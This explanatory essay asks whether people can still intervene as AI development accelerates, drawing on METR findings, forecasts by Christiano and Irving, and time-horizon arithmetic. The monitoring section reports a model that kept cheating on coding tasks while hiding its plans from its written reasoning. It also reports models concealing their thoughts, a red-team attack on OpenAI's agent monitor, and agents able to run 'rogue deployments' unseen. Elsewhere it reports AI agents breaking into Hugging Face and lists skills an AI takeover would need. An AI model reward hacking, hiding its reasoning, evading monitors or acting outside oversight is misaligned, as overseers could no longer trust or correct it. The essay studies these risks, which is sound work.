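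Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, notes that the industry is finding it harder to distinguish delegating tasks from handing over control. Assessing one tax return is a task, but assessing all of them and drafting the rules is a large part of how a state governs. A minister who can't check the results or replace the AI has delegated government without deciding to. Amodei's distinction is therefore clearest when people can still take a task back.

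Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that nobody voted on whether to build such AI, so democratic control would come only after companies had made the most important decision. In September Amodei told CBS that a group of democratic governments might need to share oversight of the technology, and that this would take years to arrange.

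## Whether intervention gets harder as AI gets more capable

Shared oversight that takes years to arrange is useful only if people can still intervene once it exists. Many researchers think the chance to intervene is shrinking, because more capable AI speeds up its own development, is harder to monitor and is more valuable to steal. Others expect intervention to get easier as accidents alert governments and AI helps people keep other AI under control. All of these changes can happen at once, so much of the dispute is about how quickly each will happen.

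### How AI research could speed itself up

Recursive self-improvement involves two opposing effects. Better AI lets a company do research faster, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Suppose a company takes 12 months to build one generation of AI. Each generation then makes research r times as fast, while the next one takes d times as much work. Generation n therefore takes:

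12 × (d/r)ⁿ⁻¹ months

New generations of AI arrive faster and faster if AI speeds up research by more than research gets harder. If each generation doubles the speed of research (r = 2) and the next is 1.5 times as hard to develop (d = 1.5), the first four generations take 12, 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months. A government that needs eight months to test each generation and respond to it falls behind at the third. If d is 2.5, the first three take 12, 15 and 19 months, so progress slows down even though AI is doing more of the work. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* notes that some economic models predict many years of progress compressed into months.

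AI companies are still at an early stage of this process. METR spent about 11 weeks this autumn examining Anthropic's internal data. It found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested AI might soon.

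Christiano expects rapid change partly because of what happened in mathematics in October. BetaKit reported that he called that month an alarming warning shot for many people and asked his Toronto audience what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier than mathematics and needs more computing power, but it also attracts more investment and attention. He sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years.

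### Monitoring systems that people can't follow

One of the best ways to monitor a frontier model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. This works only as long as the model writes down what it is really doing. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing its plans.

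Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the ability to conceal thoughts from humans is increasingly common in the most capable models, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). In October, METR described a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, attacked OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

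Earlier in the year, METR studied the best internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without people knowing. These findings come from different tests on different systems, so they are better evidence that monitoring is weak than that it is getting steadily weaker.

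Christiano told reporters that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for humans to follow, so people will have to rely on AI to review it. In early experiments described in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), one model looked for signs that another was secretly doing a second task. Its accuracy depended on the two models' relative strength. This is a problem for monitoring a company's newest model, since no stronger model exists to monitor it.

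Adding more monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions. If a second monitor's mistakes were independent of the first's, both would miss only 1%, but a second copy of the same monitor might miss the same 10%.

### Stolen weights

A company that notices a problem and stops may still be unable to slow AI development. In his interview with Patel, Christiano said that if a company built a very powerful AI and delayed releasing it, there was a good chance that someone would steal or leak the system or the techniques behind it. If China stole a superintelligence during an intelligence explosion, American companies would face a rival with the same model and might feel unable to stop, even if they saw their own systems going wrong.

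A thief with a connection carrying one gigabit a second could copy a 200-gigabyte model in 27 minutes. If the company limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take nearly two days, and security staff would have a better chance of catching it. But such a limit is harder to impose once the model serves customers from data centres around the world. Zvi thinks a company probably can't protect a model from a determined government if the model runs on all the major cloud services, but has some chance if it keeps the model to itself.

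Stealing a model doesn't give the thief the chips to run it, so export controls could limit how many copies China ran and how fast it used them to build something better. The controls wouldn't restore the time the American company had hoped to gain by waiting.

Christiano wants companies to pause improvements to their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets. His broader reason for slowing down now, given in the introduction to the lectures he and Wiblin published, is that companies could improve their security, governance and risk management, so that they can slow down again later when it matters most.

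Some people would rather save a delay for later, when researchers could study the models that are dangerous. If a month of delay just before superintelligence were worth two months now, waiting would be better only if companies were more than 50% likely to be able to slow down at that point. Christiano thinks they would struggle to do so with today's security, and an early slowdown could improve the odds. The argument for slowing down early is much weaker if companies spend the delay on things that don't improve those odds.

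### Christiano's and Irving's forecasts

Christiano gave several different estimates in November, and reports often dropped the conditions attached to them.

| What might happen | His estimate | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence within a year | About 1 in 3 | Companies don't slow down |
| AI takeover within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% | His overall view, allowing for precautions |
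| AI takeover within a year | Significantly more than 10% | Companies go at full speed, without precautions that would slow them much |
| AI takeover, no date given | About 50% | People build AI as quickly and easily as they can |

In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within a year at 4%. He told Patel that he had changed his mind about speed because of how well AI now does research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and because of METR's findings at Anthropic. He also said his most obvious past mistake was expecting AI to progress more slowly than it did. That makes it reasonable to take his short timelines seriously, but predicting AI's abilities is different from predicting whether it will overthrow a government, which nobody has a record of forecasting successfully.

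In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), an essay for TIME, Irving writes that there is about a 50% chance that AI smarter than humans will kill everyone. This estimate doesn't include cases where humans lose control of AI but survive. He thinks what people do over the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants to pause AI development now.

He argues that an AI would need only four skills: hacking, persuading people to act for it, hiding its thoughts, and coordinating many agents. Companies already train AIs in very similar skills. An AI with all four could still lack the weapons or the motive to kill everyone, so the list describes what might make a catastrophe possible but doesn't show that one is likely.

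Irving says his 50% estimate isn't precise and reflects how many basic questions about AI safety remain open. But uncertainty about those questions doesn't by itself lead to 50%. Suppose there are three independent questions, each with a 50% chance of a bad answer. The chance that everyone dies is 12.5% if that requires all three answers to be bad, but 87.5% if one bad answer is enough. A sceptic and a pessimist could therefore agree on the odds for each question and still give very different totals.

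His case for acting early doesn't depend on the exact number. He doesn't expect people to settle these questions until it is too late to change course. This is a version of the Collingridge dilemma in which people might never get the chance to make even a late and expensive correction.

Others who take the risks seriously reject such high numbers. The forecaster who writes Telling the Future thinks the chance that AI will kill everyone in the next decade is below 10%, but agrees with Amodei about slowing down because people are unprepared for large numbers of intelligent agents. The science writer Philip Ball goes further in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* and calls extinction by AI a story that the industry itself has imposed. AI companies do benefit from seeming powerful, but people worried about machine rule long before there was an AI industry, and a pause like the one Irving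 calls for would cost the industry money.

### Why intervention might get easier

Accidents can change minds faster than arguments do. In DT Next's *Loss of control*, a columnist recalls hearing Nate Soares warn about superintelligence in May and deciding that writing about it would be premature or even scaremongering. The columnist wrote about the danger after AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July, an attack Soares called "GPT's first felony", and Anthropic admitted that its models had broken into three other organisations.

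The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that after Amodei cited the attack in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call for a slower pace. Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed it. The incidents therefore led companies that would have to slow down to support intervention, but they didn't persuade Trump, whose signature a federal law would need.

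Waiting for a bigger accident is a poor plan. The accident would have to be serious enough to persuade the remaining opponents of intervention, mild enough for people to recover, and early enough to leave time for a response. More capable AI might also be better at avoiding the clumsy failures that attract attention.

A second hope is that, during the intelligence explosion, AI systems will find a better way for people to control a superintelligence. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working. AI has already sped up some other kinds of research. Business Standard describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits by proposing a design, getting a score from an automatic evaluator and trying again. Some of its circuits were at least ten times better than published ones.

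Alignment is hard to test reliably, because nobody can safely give an AI control of a country to see whether it gives the control back. A model asked to solve alignment could learn to produce proposals that merely convince the people grading them. AI is better suited to security work, since testers can check whether a repaired program still has the flaw. AI may therefore help people protect model weights and computer systems well before it helps them choose an AI's aims.

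Institutions are also adapting. The first International AI Safety Report, backed by 30 countries, came out in January 2025. By October, its organisers had decided that one report a year was too slow and had published an interim update (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*).

Outside scrutiny of Anthropic has also improved a lot. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the evidence in the company's February risk report on automated research didn't adequately support the report's conclusion, partly because it relied on a small survey with vague questions. By August, METR's staff were inside the company interviewing researchers and examining unreleased models. But Anthropic had invited them, and could decline to do so next year.

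### Physical limits on speed

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for treating AI as a normal technology is another reason for optimism. If companies and governments take decades to adopt AI fully, people can correct mistakes along the way. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, asked in September where the "intelligence explosion" was, and pointed out that OpenAI's models had made little progress on a test of real research tasks.

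Slow adoption by other businesses is less reassuring about recursive self-improvement, because an AI company can use its own model the day it finishes training. This process, which worries Christiano most, could happen inside a few companies while most businesses still use AI only for emails and spreadsheets.

A shortage of computing power could slow even these companies. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering work 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. Engineering is only part of the research work, and researchers also have to wait for chips to run their experiments. Better algorithms are in turn perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power and data. For example, if algorithms account for 70% of progress and improve 25% faster than before, overall progress is:

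0.7 × 1.25 + 0.3 ≈ 1.18 times as fast

There is good reason to distrust dramatic claims about individual productivity. Anthropic's engineers wrote eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real gain. In informal polls reported by The Indian Express, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

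METR researchers disagree about what the code figures imply. Kwa (2026) argues that an eightfold increase in code means coding agents make each researcher more than twice as productive, assuming the new code is as good as the old. In one common economic model, the productivity gain equals the increase in code raised to the power of coding's share of the work. If that share is a third, productivity doubles (8^(1/3) = 2). But a researcher who is twice as productive still has to wait for experiments to finish.

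### Whether AI progress has doubled

In its November report, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR based this on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It added that the true speed-up could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

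Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's own staff hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration. Much of the evidence came from models that the public had never seen. Without the latest of these models, the speed-up was about 1.7. This matters for intervention because anyone who could see only released models would have been slower to notice the acceleration.

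In September Anthropic had found no sustained doubling of progress caused by AI. This seems to contradict METR, but the two findings measure different things. METR's figure covers all causes of faster progress, whereas Anthropic's finding was only about AI's contribution, and whether it had lasted. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though it is very unsure of that share. If progress is twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI's contribution alone makes it:

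1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8 times as fast

Both findings could therefore be right. METR's data also ran until late October and included a model that finished training after Anthropic's assessment. Anthropic itself had estimated in September that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the company has already crossed.

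METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speed-up. Other evidence is harder to check because Anthropic removed from the public report most of what METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged this in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that publishing the details could give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

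METR lists reasons why it could be wrong in either direction. The index favours tasks that are easy to grade, so it may exaggerate AI's progress at messier work. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly from 2023 to 2025, which would make any later progress look fast by comparison. But some growth rates have risen again recently, and further automation could raise them more. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

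Revenue offers a rough check, because customers pay for what AI can do outside a test. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at a rate of 8 times a year in early 2026. But this acceleration partly reflects Anthropic's growing share of the total. If two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows 3.5 times a year and the other 10 times, their combined revenue grows 6.8 times in the first year and 8.3 times in the second, although neither company's growth rate has changed. By November, Patel was asking Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled.

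There is fairly good evidence that Anthropic has sped up, weaker evidence that its pace has doubled, and very little public evidence about whether the other companies have sped up as much.

### How far AI could advance during a delay

One way to compare the speed of AI with the speed of governments is to use time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic put the doubling time at roughly four months in June. Over t months, horizons then grow by a factor of:

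2^(t/4)

The table shows how far AI would advance during several possible delays, and how far it would advance at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

| Length of time | Doublings at four months each | Growth in horizon | Growth at the older rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 14-day waiting period | 0.12 | 1.1 times | 1.05 times |
| Its six-week training delay | 0.35 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
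| A 90-day waiting period | 0.74 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| A two-year treaty process | 6 | 64 times | 11 times |

If AI starts at tasks that take a person 16 hours, two years at the faster rate would bring it to tasks that take 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Diplomats who negotiated for those two years would end up regulating much more capable AI than they had begun discussing. A six-week delay, by contrast, is only about a third of the time it takes for task length to double.

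These figures assume that the doubling time stays constant, which can't last forever. At one doubling every four months, a one-hour horizon would double 39 times in the 13 years between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and reach more than 60 million years. Progress could also speed up if AI does more of the research, in which case the table understates the problem.

The calculation also treats a delay as a complete stop. Anthropic postponed only pretraining and continued smaller research projects, so the delay probably set it back by less than a third of a doubling, and it didn't stop anyone else. A horizon 64 times as long also doesn't make an AI 64 times as dangerous, because completing a long software project with clear instructions is very different from running a secret campaign against people who are trying to stop it.

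An AI that needed to succeed at every step of a takeover would also need to be very reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80%. METR fits an S-shaped curve to a model's successes and failures. If a curve through those two points held at every success rate, the horizon at 99% would be about seven seconds, though that is far outside the range where anyone should trust the curve.

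Longer horizons are now hard to measure. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes METR's original method, which times human experts to put tasks ranging from a second to about eight hours on a common scale. In May 2026 METR said that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. If a model completes nearly every task in the test, its horizon is long, but the test can't determine how long.

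*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* calls for tasks that take people between 16 hours and five days. Timing three experts on each of 20 five-day (40-hour) tasks would take 2,400 hours and cost $240,000 at $100 an hour, compared with $6,000 for 20 one-hour tasks. If horizons kept doubling every four months, the new tasks would become too short as well. They would extend the range by just over five months, because a 40-hour task is only 2.5 times as long as a 16-hour one.

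Governments therefore can't rely on a precise measurement to decide when to act, but they can respond faster. The first ozone treaty, in 1985, set no limits on CFCs, and governments took another two and a half years to agree on limits in the Montreal Protocol. They can move even faster by using existing powers. Earlier in 2026, the US government made Anthropic disable two models without needing a new law or treaty.
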